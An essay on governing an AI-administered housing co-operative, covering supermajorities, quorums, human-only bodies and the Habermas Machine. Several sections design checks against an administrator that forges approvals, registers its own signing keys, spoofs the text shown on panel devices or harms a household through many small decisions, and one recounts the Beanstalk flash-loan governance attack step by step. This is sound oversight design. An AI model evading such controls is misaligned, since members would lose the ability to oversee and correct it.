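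A limit on the total is usually better. If the co-operative may never owe more than £200,000 without a vote, it doesn't matter how many loans the administrator takes out, when it takes them out or whether they serve one purpose. For repairs, the charter can cap both the size of each order and the total spent on each building over a rolling 12 months.

Small decisions can also add up to serious harm. The administrator might fine a household in January, withdraw its parking space in March, and keep its leaking window at the bottom of the repairs list all autumn. Each decision is minor and within the administrator's powers, but together they may drive the household out, just as an eviction by the panel would. A spending cap won't detect this, so the administrator's decisions have to be counted for each household. A human should read the whole file after the third decision against the same household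 within a year.

### When humans do nothing

A reserved list also needs a rule for what happens to a proposal if the panel doesn't answer within, say, 21 days. The proposal could go ahead, lapse or pass to someone else, and this choice may matter more than the vote if meetings often fail because too few people attend.

Letting a proposal go ahead after a period of silence prevents delays, but it rewards an administrator for giving poor notice. The administrator could get an eviction approved by sending the papers in August, when three of the five panel members are away. That silence would fail Simmons's conditions for counting as consent. Even if silence met those conditions, a third party shouldn't lose her home because of it, so silence on an eviction should always count as a refusal.

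That rule would be dangerous if it applied to everything. If replacing the fire doors costs more than the administrator may spend and the panel fails to meet, the doors stay as they are and the residents bear a risk that nobody chose. A better default is the smallest temporary measure that keeps people safe, such as hiring a night watch for two weeks, while the request passes to a deputy panel. If the building insurance is about to run out, the administrator should be able to renew the policy for a month, but not sign a new one for five years.

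A default should therefore preserve what people already have, prevent serious harm and leave the final choice open. Delaware's 30-day rule for companies without a manager meets only part of this standard. It keeps the business running by requiring the member to step in, but a member that would rather keep managing the company itself risks losing it.

### Forged approvals

An approval reaches the administrator as a message that anyone might have written. A member who wants a larger flat could send an email that appears to come from the panel. The administrator might also mistake draft minutes for a final decision, or record a vote that never took place. So the administrator shouldn't be the only judge of whether an approval is genuine, even if it is usually good at spotting fakes.

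Digital signatures solve much of this problem. Each panel member has a device that holds a secret key and produces a code from that key and the exact text of the decision. A separate program, which the administrator cannot change, checks the code with a matching public key. If someone alters "flat 31" to "flat 13", the check fails. The text should include the date, an expiry date and a unique case number, so that nobody can reuse an old approval.

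The co-operative could require signatures from three of the five panel members. A thief with one member's signing device then couldn't approve anything, and the panel could still approve decisions if two members lost their devices. If each device has a 2% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is about 1 in 13,000. If the co-operative required only one signature, a single device would be enough, and the chance of at least one falling into the wrong hands is about 1 in 10.

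That calculation fails if the devices share a weakness. If the administrator installs the software on all five, one fault or one dishonest update could compromise them together. All five could also be compromised if the administrator writes the text shown on their screens, because panel members might read "repayment plan" and sign "eviction". Each device should therefore come from someone other than the administrator's supplier and display the full text its owner is about to sign.

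The co-operative also has to control who counts as a panel member. After each election, the secretary should hand over the devices in person and register the new keys with the checking program. If the administrator could register keys itself, it could add three signatories of its own and approve anything on the list.

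## When a supermajority protects members, and when it protects the administrator

The co-operative's members vote together on a few large matters, such as borrowing £2 million against the buildings, and the charter must set how many of them have to agree. Locke's default was a simple majority, but many organisations require a larger one, called a supermajority, for their most serious decisions. This requirement can protect members from one another, but it can also protect the administrator from the members, depending on what happens when a vote falls short.

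### Why more than half

In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau gave two rules for deciding how large a majority to require. Graver questions should require a majority closer to unanimity, and more urgent ones may be settled by a smaller margin, down to a single vote if the decision cannot wait. By these rules, a mortgage on every home needs well over half the votes, but a bare majority can decide whether to leave a block with a cracked wall tonight. Rousseau demanded unanimity only for the original agreement to form a community, and people who reject that agreement remain outside the community.

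He didn't explain where between half and unanimity the line should fall. One way to set it is to compare what supporters would gain with what opponents would lose. Suppose each supporter gains G from a change and each opponent loses L. If a share *s* of the members support it, the change does more good than harm only if *s*G is greater than (1 − *s*)L, so *s* must be greater than L/(L + G). That threshold is one half if L equals G, two thirds if L is twice G, and three quarters if L is three times G. New allocation priorities could easily require more than a simple majority by this test, since a household that drops to the back of the queue after eight years probably loses more than a newly favoured one gains.

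The case for simple majority is strong when every member has the same amount at stake. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) proves that, if voters expect everyone's future preferences to be independent and to follow the same odds, simple majority is the only rule that voters using it would choose to keep. They would keep it because it satisfies the most people each time. But the proof depends only on the number of satisfied voters, not on how much each of them cares, so it doesn't cover decisions that hurt the losers badly.

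A very large majority can also be a bad sign. Rousseau thought near-unanimity normally showed a healthy community, but that it also appears when people have lost their freedom, because fear and flattery turn voting into applause. If the administrator counts the votes and also decides whose window to repair first, a 98% vote to keep it might show only that members are wary of opposing it. A secret ballot counted by humans would remove most of this doubt.

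### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned the choice of a threshold into a calculation. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. She faces two costs:

- The cost of being outvoted is what she expects to lose from decisions that other people make against her interests. It falls as the threshold rises, and reaches zero at unanimity, because she can then veto anything that would harm her.
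- The cost of reaching agreement is the time and bargaining that a decision takes, including the good bargains that never happen. It rises with the threshold, and very steeply near unanimity. If one member of a coalition asks too much, the others can usually find someone else, but when every vote is essential, each member can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal.

If K of N members must agree, the best K is the one that minimises the sum of these two costs. The table gives invented figures for the co-operative's decisions about large loans, in pounds per household over ten years.

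| Votes needed | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | £900 | £100 | £1,000 |
| Two thirds | £500 | £200 | £700 |
| Three quarters | £350 | £300 | £650 |
| Nine tenths | £150 | £900 | £1,050 |
| Everyone | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |

A three-quarters majority is the cheapest rule for the loans. Being outvoted on the laundry rota might cost a tenth as much, which would make a simple majority cheapest, at £190. If the loans were urgent, so that reaching agreement cost twice as much, the cheapest rule for them would drop to two thirds, at £900. The model therefore supports both of Rousseau's rules, and it implies that one organisation should use different thresholds for different decisions.

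Requiring more than half the votes prevents a group from passing two contradictory motions. Under a 49% rule, 196 of 400 households could pass a motion to take out a loan, and another 196 could pass a motion not to. Buchanan and Tullock therefore go too far in seeing nothing special about a simple majority and writing that 51% "would not seem to be much preferable to 49 per cent".

The model also does not always give a single best threshold. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) points out that several thresholds can be equally good, and that the best option may be an extreme, either unanimity or leaving the matter to private choice. No co-operative could estimate the figures in the table precisely enough to choose between two thirds and three quarters. But it could tell a grave decision from a trivial one, which is most of what it needs to set its thresholds.

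A more serious limitation, which Buchanan and Tullock accept, is that their argument fails where a dominant group can foresee its own advantage. Suppose 280 households own their flats, 120 rent, and the two groups vote as blocs. A two-thirds rule requires 267 votes, which the owners can reach alone, so it doesn't protect the tenants. A three-quarters rule requires 300 and would protect them, but the owners have no reason to agree to it. The tenants would do better with a rule that no vote can override, such as equal treatment in the repairs queue.

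### Stopping majorities from going in circles

Supermajorities can also make decisions more stable. Suppose the members are choosing between the AI administrator, an elected committee and a human management firm, and hold these views:

- 140 households prefer the AI, then the committee, then the firm.
- 130 prefer the committee, then the firm, then the AI.
- 130 prefer the firm, then the AI, then the committee.

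The AI beats the committee by 270 votes to 130, the committee beats the firm by 270 to 130, and the firm beats the AI by 260 to 140. The estate could change its management at every meeting without anybody changing their mind. Ingham (2013) describes a country with the same problem over a war. Whether the government escalates, withdraws or carries on as before, a majority would have preferred one of the other two courses.

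A two-thirds rule would break the co-operative's cycle, because 260 votes would no longer be enough for the firm to replace the AI. But a cycle could survive the rule with four options and four groups of 100 households whose rankings rotate in the same way, because each option would lose to another by 300 to 100. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) points out that cycles are possible under any rule short of unanimity unless voters' preferences are limited in some way.

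Caplin and Nalebuff found limits under which 64% is always enough. Imagine marking each household's ideal policy as a point. If the only issue is the rent, the points lie on a line. If the issues are the rent and the share of it that goes on repairs, they lie on a plane, and *n* issues need *n* dimensions. The result then rests on two assumptions:

1. Each household prefers whichever proposal is closer to its own ideal. (Their condition is somewhat more general than this.)
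2. The ideals fill a region without gaps or dents. They may be denser in some parts than in others, but they must not form separate clusters. The technical condition is that their density is concave.

When the ideals are spread evenly, the threshold that prevents cycles is

1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))^*n*

To see why, take a vote between two proposals on a plane. Each household prefers the proposal on its side of the line halfway between them. By a theorem of geometry, if a straight line divides the households, the side without the average of all their ideal points can't hold more than the share given by the formula. So if a proposal wins a larger share than that, the average must be on its side, and an imaginary household at that point would prefer it too. One household's preferences don't go in circles, so the series of winning proposals can't either.

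With one issue, the formula gives 1 − 1/2, or 50%, so a simple majority is enough. With two issues, it gives 1 − (2/3)², or about 55.6%, which means 223 of the 400 households. With three, it gives about 57.8%. However many issues there are, the figure never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%, which is where the 64% comes from. An uneven spread can raise the threshold slightly for a given number of issues, but not past that limit.

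The result is useful for budgets and rents, where members broadly agree and differ only by degrees. It is less useful if one camp wants playgrounds and another wants silence, because the second assumption then fails. It is also unclear whether members' views about who should run the estate can be measured as distances. A rule that prevents cycles can also make a bad arrangement as hard to change as a good one.

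### The objection that supermajorities favour the status quo

In *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004), the political scientist Anthony McGann makes this last point into a general case against supermajorities. He argues that they protect only the minorities that existing arrangements already suit. A minority that suffers under those arrangements needs change, which a supermajority makes harder to get. McGann even sees some good in cycles, where no majority is secure. A losing group can always try to tempt away part of the winning side, so the winners have a reason not to treat anyone too badly.

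In *Counting the Many* (2013), Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules fail to show voters equal respect. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote against a change counts for as much as two votes in favour, although nobody has shown that opponents of change have better judgement. For constitutional changes, she prefers simple majorities combined with delays and repeated discussion.

One reply is that some existing arrangements deserve special protection. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) says that in political elections it is hard to dispute neutrality, the principle that a voting rule should treat all options alike. But it allows that people might reasonably want a constitution to change only with overwhelming support.

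Robert Goodin and Christian List defend supermajorities differently in *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2006). They argue that the bias comes from asymmetrical rules, under which one option needs two thirds and the other wins if the first falls short. A symmetrical rule requires two thirds for either option. If neither gets two thirds, the group has reached no decision and has to settle the matter another way, for instance by leaving it to smaller groups. The members of each block could then decide for themselves whether to have a night porter.

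A symmetrical rule formally removes this bias, but somebody still has to run the estate when a vote settles nothing. If 230 households want to keep the administrator and 170 want to remove it, neither side has the supermajority it needs, and the next flat must still be allocated. Whoever allocates it in the meantime has the advantage that the rule was meant to remove.

McGann and Schwartzberg's objection is therefore strongest where failing to decide does harm. A three-quarters rule is easier to defend for a vote to borrow £2 million than for a vote to change outdated allocation priorities. If the loan vote fails, the households' homes are as safe as before, unless the money was for something like a collapsing roof. But if the priorities stay as they are, a disabled couple may wait another two years for a flat they can use.

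### Appointing and removing the administrator

Suppose the charter requires two thirds of all 400 member households to vote to remove the AI administrator. Removal then takes 267 votes, so 134 households can keep the administrator in place even if the other 266 vote to remove it. The 134 don't need to vote, because staying away has the same effect as voting to keep it. A rule that seems to protect members therefore lets a third of them overrule the rest. Randolph objected to Jefferson's proposed powers over Louisiana for much the same reason.

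The usual case for a high threshold fails here because it assumes that nothing happens without agreement. Under that assumption, a member in Buchanan and Tullock's model who can veto every collective decision suffers nothing from such decisions. But once the co-operative has an administrator, the administrator keeps issuing fines and allocating flats when members cannot agree. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock note that handing decisions to one person removes the need to bargain but exposes everyone else to decisions they may dislike. A higher threshold for removing the administrator increases that exposure.

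It is better to require a high threshold to delegate and a simple majority to revoke. Appointing an AI administrator is grave and rarely urgent, so both of Rousseau's rules allow a high threshold. Removing one may be urgent, because a bad administrator does harm every day it stays. Renewal should also need only a simple majority. If it needed two thirds, 134 households could dismiss an administrator that 266 wanted to keep.

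Existing organisations often make it easier to remove the people in charge than to change the rules. UK company law requires this for directors. Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system, also does this. Its current constitution, version 1.9 (Debian, 2022), requires three votes in favour for every one against to pass an amendment, and two to one to override its Technical Committee. Recalling the elected Project Leader, or overriding one of the Leader's delegates, needs only a simple majority.

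Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether an AI administrator is already in place. If 232 households, or 58%, support one, that is too few to appoint it but enough to keep it. Two estates with identical members could therefore end up with different managers. A reasonable justification is that changing managers is expensive, and members shouldn't have to do it every time opinion moves by a few per cent. Critics of AI administration will like this arrangement less than supporters will.

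There is also a good case against making revocation easy:

- A passing majority could dismiss the administrator in anger. If it raises the rent by 9% to pay for fire doors, 201 households might vote it out in May and regret doing so by August, and under the two-thirds rule 134 households could then stop it from coming back.
- An administrator may need some independence from the majority to treat a minority fairly. Many countries make judges hard to dismiss for this reason. If an administrator's supplier loses the contract whenever 201 households are unhappy, the supplier has a reason to build a system that favours those households in the repairs queue.
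- The majority may agree on nothing except dismissal. In the earlier example, 260 households preferred the firm to the AI, but 270 preferred the committee to the firm.

These risks are real, but the co-operative can reduce them without giving a third of its members a veto. It can require two simple-majority votes six weeks apart, so that a proposal first passed in anger fails unless a majority still supports it at the second meeting. This is close to Schwartzberg's preference for delay. The charter can also protect minorities directly, by guaranteeing equal treatment and a right of appeal, so that their safety doesn't depend on keeping one particular system.

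Germany's constitution offers a possible model for the third problem. Its parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor at the same time. The co-operative could ask members to choose a replacement when they vote on dismissal, but dismissal shouldn't depend on that choice. Otherwise, members couldn't remove an administrator without a replacement ready, however badly it behaved. If members can't agree on a replacement, an elected committee should take over automatically.

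Six weeks is a long time to leave a dangerous administrator in charge, so suspending it should be easier than dismissing it. In Debian, a resolution to override the Leader can put the disputed decision on hold at once if enough developers sponsor it (ten at the project's present size). The developers then vote immediately on whether the decision should stand until the full vote. The co-operative could let 20 households suspend a single decision in the same way, and let the elected secretary suspend the administrator itself until the first of the two votes.

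### Turnout and quorums

All these thresholds depend on whom the charter counts. If it requires two thirds of the votes cast and 80 households vote, 54 households, or 13.5% of the members, can carry the motion. If it requires two thirds of all members, the motion needs 267 households and cannot pass at a meeting of 80.

A small vote can still be good evidence about a question of fact. List showed in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (2004) that, if voters judge independently and each is equally likely to be right, the strength of the evidence depends on the winning margin in votes rather than the percentage. On that basis, a vote of 54 to 26 is as good a guide to whether the boiler is safe as a vote of 214 to 186. But an appointment is more than a question of fact, because it gives the administrator power over the 320 households that did not vote. They accepted majority decisions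 when they joined, but the co-operative has a stronger claim to their agreement if it gave them proper notice and didn't let a very small number of people decide.

A quorum, or minimum level of participation, is the usual remedy. The simplest kind requires a certain number of people to vote, but opponents can sometimes win by staying away. The rule suggested earlier, which reduces the administrator to a caretaker if fewer than 100 households vote in March, has this weakness. Suppose 95 households want to renew its appointment and 20 don't. If they all vote, the administrator wins easily. If 16 of the opponents stay at home, only 99 households vote, and the administrator becomes a caretaker even though 95 of them voted to renew its appointment.

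Debian avoids the problem by counting support instead of attendance. Every ballot includes a default option, "None of the above". A proposal stays in the running only if enough voters rank it above the default, so opponents gain nothing by abstaining. The number needed is 3Q, where Q is half the square root of the number of developers. For N developers, that makes the quorum

3 × √N / 2

The project adopted the formula in December 1998 as part of its first constitution (Debian, 1998). Because of the square root, the quorum grows more slowly than the membership. An organisation of 100 people would need 15 supporters, or 15%, and one of 10,000 would need 150, or 1.5%. The co-operative's 400 households would need 30, or 7.5%.

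In the April 2026 leadership election, the project had 1,039 developers, which made the quorum 48.35. The only candidate was Sruthi Chandran; 289 voters preferred her to "None of the above", and 50 had the opposite preference (Debian, 2026). The quorum was easy to meet, as it always has been in these elections. Turnout fell from about 60% of developers in 1999, the first year covered by the figures Debian (2026) posted to its mailing list, to 33% in 2026. It was lowest in 2016, at under 28%, but even then the number of voters was nearly six times the quorum.

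Such a low quorum does little more than stop a dozen friends from making decisions for everyone. That suits Debian, where developers can leave freely and nobody has to do any work for the project. The same quorum would be too weak for appointing a co-operative's administrator. An appointment could instead need two thirds of the votes cast and at least 150 households in favour, so a vote of 54 to 26 would fail.

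Removing the administrator should require a lower quorum than appointing it. Turnout is likely to be lowest on estates where members have stopped paying attention, so a high quorum would make the administrator hardest to remove there. Debian's figure of 30 supporters seems about right for the first of the two votes. If 31 households vote to dismiss the administrator and 20 vote to keep it, the other 349 have six weeks to come to the second meeting. For the March renewal, the charter could drop the 100-voter rule and require a majority with at least 60 households in favour.

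### Borrowed votes

A supermajority also gives little protection if someone can acquire votes cheaply, as members of Beanstalk discovered in April 2022. Beanstalk was a DAO on Ethereum that issued a digital currency designed to stay close to one dollar. It gave people voting power in proportion to the assets they deposited. Its emergency procedure let a proposal with two thirds of the votes take effect after one day instead of the usual longer period.

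On 16 April, the attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets to themselves. A companion proposal was for a donation to Ukraine. The next day, the attacker took out about $1 billion in flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within a single blockchain transaction, so the lender needs no security. In that one transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two thirds of the voting power, passed the proposal, emptied the fund and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept a little under $80 million.

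The vote met the threshold, but that required only depositing enough money for a few seconds. A higher threshold would have helped little, because the attacker could have taken a larger loan. If everyone else holds V votes, an attacker needs 2V to reach two thirds and 9V to reach nine tenths. The one-day wait didn't help either, because it applied to the proposal and not to the votes. If only people who held voting power when the proposal appeared could have voted on it, the borrowed deposits would not have counted.

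One person, one vote prevents this kind of attack, because nobody can borrow 267 neighbours' votes for a few seconds and a rich member gets only one vote. But the rule works only if each vote belongs to a real and separate person. Someone could invent members, or an investor could buy 40 flats and fill them with people who vote as instructed. Only households that were members when notice of a motion went out should therefore be able to vote on it, and humans should check the register against the people who live there.

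A supplier can also still buy votes, and when turnout is low it needs fewer of them. Suppose it secretly offers £200 to every household that votes for its system. Winning the appointment costs £10,800 if 54 votes are enough, but at least £30,000 if it needs 150, and more people then have to keep the secret. A secret ballot also makes bribery less attractive, because the supplier can't check how the households it paid voted.

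## What human-only bodies add, and whether people value it

A human-only body is an assembly, panel or court in which only humans deliberate and vote. Rules about registers and secret ballots are written as if every voter were a person, but an AI system could also sit on a panel or vote on an appeal, and it might read the papers more carefully than some of the human members. Whether the co-operative should keep AI out of a body depends on what that body is for.

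### Three bodies for the co-operative

The co-operative already has an assembly of all its members and an elected panel of five that hears eviction cases and approves new models. Neither is well placed to study a hard question for several weeks or to hear complaints about the elected panel. A panel drawn by lot could study the hard questions, and an appeals court could hear the complaints.

| | Full assembly | Panel drawn by lot | Appeals court |
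|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | All 400 households | 20 members, who serve for one inquiry | One member drawn by lot and two people from other co-operatives, for three years |
| Agenda | Decisions reserved to members, plus anything 20 households propose | One question a year from the assembly, such as whether the allocation priorities still work | Any appeal from a person whom a decision affects, including outsiders |
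| Information | The lottery panel's report and statements from both sides, 21 days ahead | Files, witnesses and an adviser whom the panel chooses | The full record, test results for the model and a hearing |
| Voting | One vote per household, by secret ballot | Simple majority, with a minority report if anyone wants one | Two of three judges, with signed reasons |
| Force | Binds all members | A recommendation on which the assembly must vote | Binds the administrator and the elected panel in that case |

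Public bodies have often used panels drawn by lot. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes them as a way for a population to consent collectively to uses of its data. It describes citizens' assemblies of about 100 people that meet for about 20 days, and citizens' councils, often of 15 people, that meet for a day or two. Members first learn about the subject, then deliberate and make recommendations.

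The organisers usually hold two lotteries, one to draw a random pool of people and another to pick a balanced group from it. The second lottery matters in a small organisation. If 120 of the 400 households rent, tenants' fair share of 20 seats is six, but a single lottery would give them three or fewer about one time in ten. The co-operative could avoid this by drawing six tenants and 14 owners separately.

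A lottery also reaches members who would never stand for election, such as a nurse who works nights, if the co-operative pays her for her time. A supplier can't win over the panel's members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. But the other 380 households didn't choose these 20 people and can't vote them out, so the panel should only make recommendations.

The appeals court needs judges from elsewhere because nearly everyone on the estate has a friend or an enemy in any dispute. It can cancel an eviction or order a new allocation, but if it thinks a rule is unfair, it has to send the rule back to the assembly. *Self-governing systems* (2025) includes disciplinary procedures that people can appeal against among the things that groups of people and AI systems need to govern themselves for long.

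### Three reasons to keep AI out of the vote

Members of the assembly have equal standing because they all live with the result. If they raise the rent, everyone who voted for the rise pays it, whereas an AI system pays no rent and needs no home. One vote each would also mean little for software, since a supplier can run one copy or a thousand. This is a good reason to exclude AI from the assembly and the lottery panel, but not from the appeals court, where two of the three judges live somewhere else.

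Another reason is that members owe one another explanations. Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that AI cannot take part in the shared judgement and public argument through which a community makes its laws its own. A language model can write reasons, often more clearly than a tired neighbour. But a member who argues against a family's request may meet them on the stairs the next day and need their support next year, which gives her a reason to argue fairly that software lacks. A secret ballot weakens this argument, because nobody has to explain a vote that nobody else can see. So it supports keeping the discussion human more than keeping the vote human.

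The bodies also have to judge the administrator independently. An administrator that voted on its own renewal would be judging its own case, and so would another copy of the same model. *Self-governing systems* also warns that an AI system may be a proxy for people outside the group, which in the co-operative would mean the supplier. The need for independence excludes the administrator and related models from votes about its work, but not every AI system. An unrelated model might be fairly independent, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Human judges may also lack independence, particularly if they read only what the administrator sends them.

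The case for a complete ban is therefore clearest for the assembly. It is weaker for the court, where it rests mainly on the value of having named people who sign the reasons for its rulings and can lose their posts if they judge badly.

### What exclusion costs

Keeping AI out of the vote may lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose each of the court's three judges independently gives the right answer to a question of fact 70% of the time. Their majority is then right about 78% of the time. If an AI system that is right 90% of the time replaced one of them, the majority would be right about 87% of the time.

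If accuracy is all that matters, this calculation supports abolishing the court rather than giving AI a seat on it. The AI system would be right 90% of the time if it decided alone, so the two remaining judges only make the result worse. The calculation also applies only to questions with a right answer that someone can check, such as whether a household paid its rent in March, and not to how much patience a family deserves. On questions of fact, the court can treat the system's answer as evidence and will usually follow it.

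AI can also help a human-only body without voting. How much control it gains depends on the job:

- **Translating** is the easiest job to allow. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, suggests that removing language barriers could help marginalised groups to take part. A neighbour who speaks both languages can check the result.
- **Summarising** is riskier, because a reader can't see what a summary omits. If the administrator reduces 90 letters to two pages, it may leave out the only one about damp. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, doubts that today's models are neutral enough for such work, and expects people to spend the time they save on managing the software.
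- **Drafting** shapes the debate, because people tend to amend the text in front of them instead of starting again. Members should be able to put a text of their own beside the AI's.
- **Voting** settles the matter, and a human-only body reserves it to people.

AI help with adding arguments is harder to classify. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a chatbot widened the range of arguments that groups considered, even when they knew it was an AI. The lottery panel would lose that benefit if it refused such help. It could ask an AI system for a written list of arguments it may have missed before the discussion starts, and then discuss them without the AI.

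Members may also question a chatbot privately before they vote, and its answers could change their minds. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging that influence by comparing it with the influence of Deliberative Polls, where people discuss an issue after reading balanced material. In its experiment, people talked to a chatbot about the proposals that the polls had covered, while a control group talked to one about travel.

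A more ambitious idea is to have AI agents deliberate in place of the members. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even a very fast AI mediator doesn't save participants much effort, because they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An agent that represented the nurse would save her an evening, but her part in the decision would rest on a prediction of what she thinks. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested such agents on Korean policy questions and found that looking like a real debate, matching the population's views and changing position because of what others say are separate properties. A convincing transcript is therefore poor evidence of what 400 real households would have decided.

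### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on AI as a drafter concerns the Habermas Machine, a system built largely at Google DeepMind. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. A round worked as follows:

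1. About five people each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model wrote many possible group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The participants ranked the statements that the system returned and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
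4. The system wrote revised statements. The participants ranked those and then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people for 75 groups and made one person in each group the mediator. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and their statements didn't go through a round of criticism. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

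The groups were also less divided afterwards. The gap between the shares of people on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change. But they read opinions on a screen instead of talking to each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that the system works better than a meeting. Groups also seemed to converge in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the procedure matters at least as much as who writes the statement.

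The result that should most interest the co-operative's tenants is that writing criticisms helped the people who started in the minority. Where groups disagreed, the minority averaged 29% of the group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers then held an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly heard no experts, and the system couldn't check facts, so a group that started out misinformed might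 have agreed on something false.

The system had no vote, but it chose which of its candidate statements people saw, a power that is harder to notice than a vote. If the co-operative used such a system, it should also publish the rejected statements.

Later work is more cautious about using the system in large groups. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that statements written to win many people's approval may be short and bland. It is also hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody held. They suggest starting with small groups and combining their results. The 400 households could form 40 tables of ten, grouped into four clusters of ten tables, and the members of each table could check their own statement before it went to the cluster. They also suggest letting a human facilitator edit the system's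 drafts, and acknowledge that private mediation may lack the trust and empathy that people build face to face.

Other critics object to the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. This objection is serious for allocations. Everyone could endorse a statement that both the family of five and the disabled couple deserve a good home without settling who gets the ground-floor flat. The lottery panel would be more useful if it set out exactly where members disagree, so that the assembly could vote on those points.

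### Letting members write the administrator's rules

Members could also influence the administrator's decisions in advance by writing the principles it follows. Anthropic trains its Claude models on written principles that it calls a constitution. Abiri approves of publishing such principles but objects that a private company wrote them. He proposes that the public in each country write a constitution for AI in four stages. People first learn about the subject, then put forward ideas and concerns. A small group next drafts the text away from public pressure, and finally the public debates and ratifies it.

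Abiri would also create AI Courts to interpret the text. Suppose a lending system rejects qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than it rejects similar white applicants. Someone could complain to the court, which would decide whether the system had broken the principle of fairness and publish its ruling. Developers would then use the rulings to train later models, since retraining a model after every case would cost too much. The proposal, which Abiri calls a thought experiment, depends on this training working as its developers claim.

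The co-operative can't train its own model, but it can write the instructions for one. Schneider imagines online communities doing this, each with a plain-language constitution for the agent that runs it. Members could perhaps override the agent by a supermajority vote, though a simple majority would be better, for the same reasons as with removal. In the co-operative, the lottery panel could draft the constitution, the assembly could ratify it and the appeals court could interpret it. If the court ruled that an unused door key doesn't prove a flat is empty, the ruling could become part of the administrator's instructions the next day. The elected panel should still test the administrator on similar cases, because a model may not follow its written instructions.

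A court is of little use to people who can't reach it or can't get a decision changed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) sets out what a proper "second look" requires. People need to know how to appeal, and impartial reviewers must answer by a published deadline. The reviewers need full access to the record, including material about the model where the decision depends on it, and the provider must not choose which cases they hear. A successful appeal should correct the decision and, where necessary, the rule behind it. Abiri adds that silence should not count as rejection. The co-operative could suspend a fine or an eviction until the court has answered.

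In the 2026 paper, Abiri also calls for rules that come from institutions people already recognise, in language they can follow. But he is writing about perceived legitimacy, so his principles are mainly advice on how to earn acceptance. A fair appeal is worth having even if it doesn't make anyone more accepting.

### Do people value human decision-makers?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers describe a decision and vary who makes it. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, by Starke and Lünich, reports a preregistered online experiment with 572 people. It compared three ways of setting the EU's budget: by politicians alone, as now, by AI alone, or by both together. Respondents judged politicians alone the most democratic in terms of whose views count. They rated politicians with AI no lower than politicians alone for the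 quality of the process and the results, but tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) tested more degrees of human involvement, in policing, school admissions and refugee relocation. People rated decisions fairest when they used a machine's predictions with a lot of human involvement, and least fair when a machine made them alone. This suits the co-operative's arrangement for evictions, in which the administrator prepares the case and the elected panel decides it.

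Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, gave respondents short descriptions of public decisions that varied in importance, human oversight, data and errors. The importance of a decision affected how legitimate respondents thought it was for an algorithm to make it. Human oversight raised perceived legitimacy, even when the system was likely to make significant errors. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a companion study of companies, found that notices and impact statements generally did not raise it. So a co-operative that wants its members' acceptance would probably gain more from an appeals court than from more notices.

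*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a German experiment, run in February 2025, on using AI in the discussion itself. Each of the 1,850 respondents saw six tasks in running a public deliberation, three randomly assigned to humans and three to AI. They were less willing to join sessions that AI would help to run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. As *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* notes, they judged only descriptions, not an AI's actual work, so the result is compatible with the preference for the Habermas Machine's statements. People can dislike the idea of an AI mediator and still prefer what it writes. But if sceptics stay away from the co-operative's meetings, the assembly loses the members most likely to question the administrator.

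These findings may not fully apply to a membership body. The respondents were judging imagined arrangements, mostly in governments or firms, and had never voted to appoint the system. The co-operative's members might be more forgiving of an administrator they chose, or less forgiving if it had refused them a flat.

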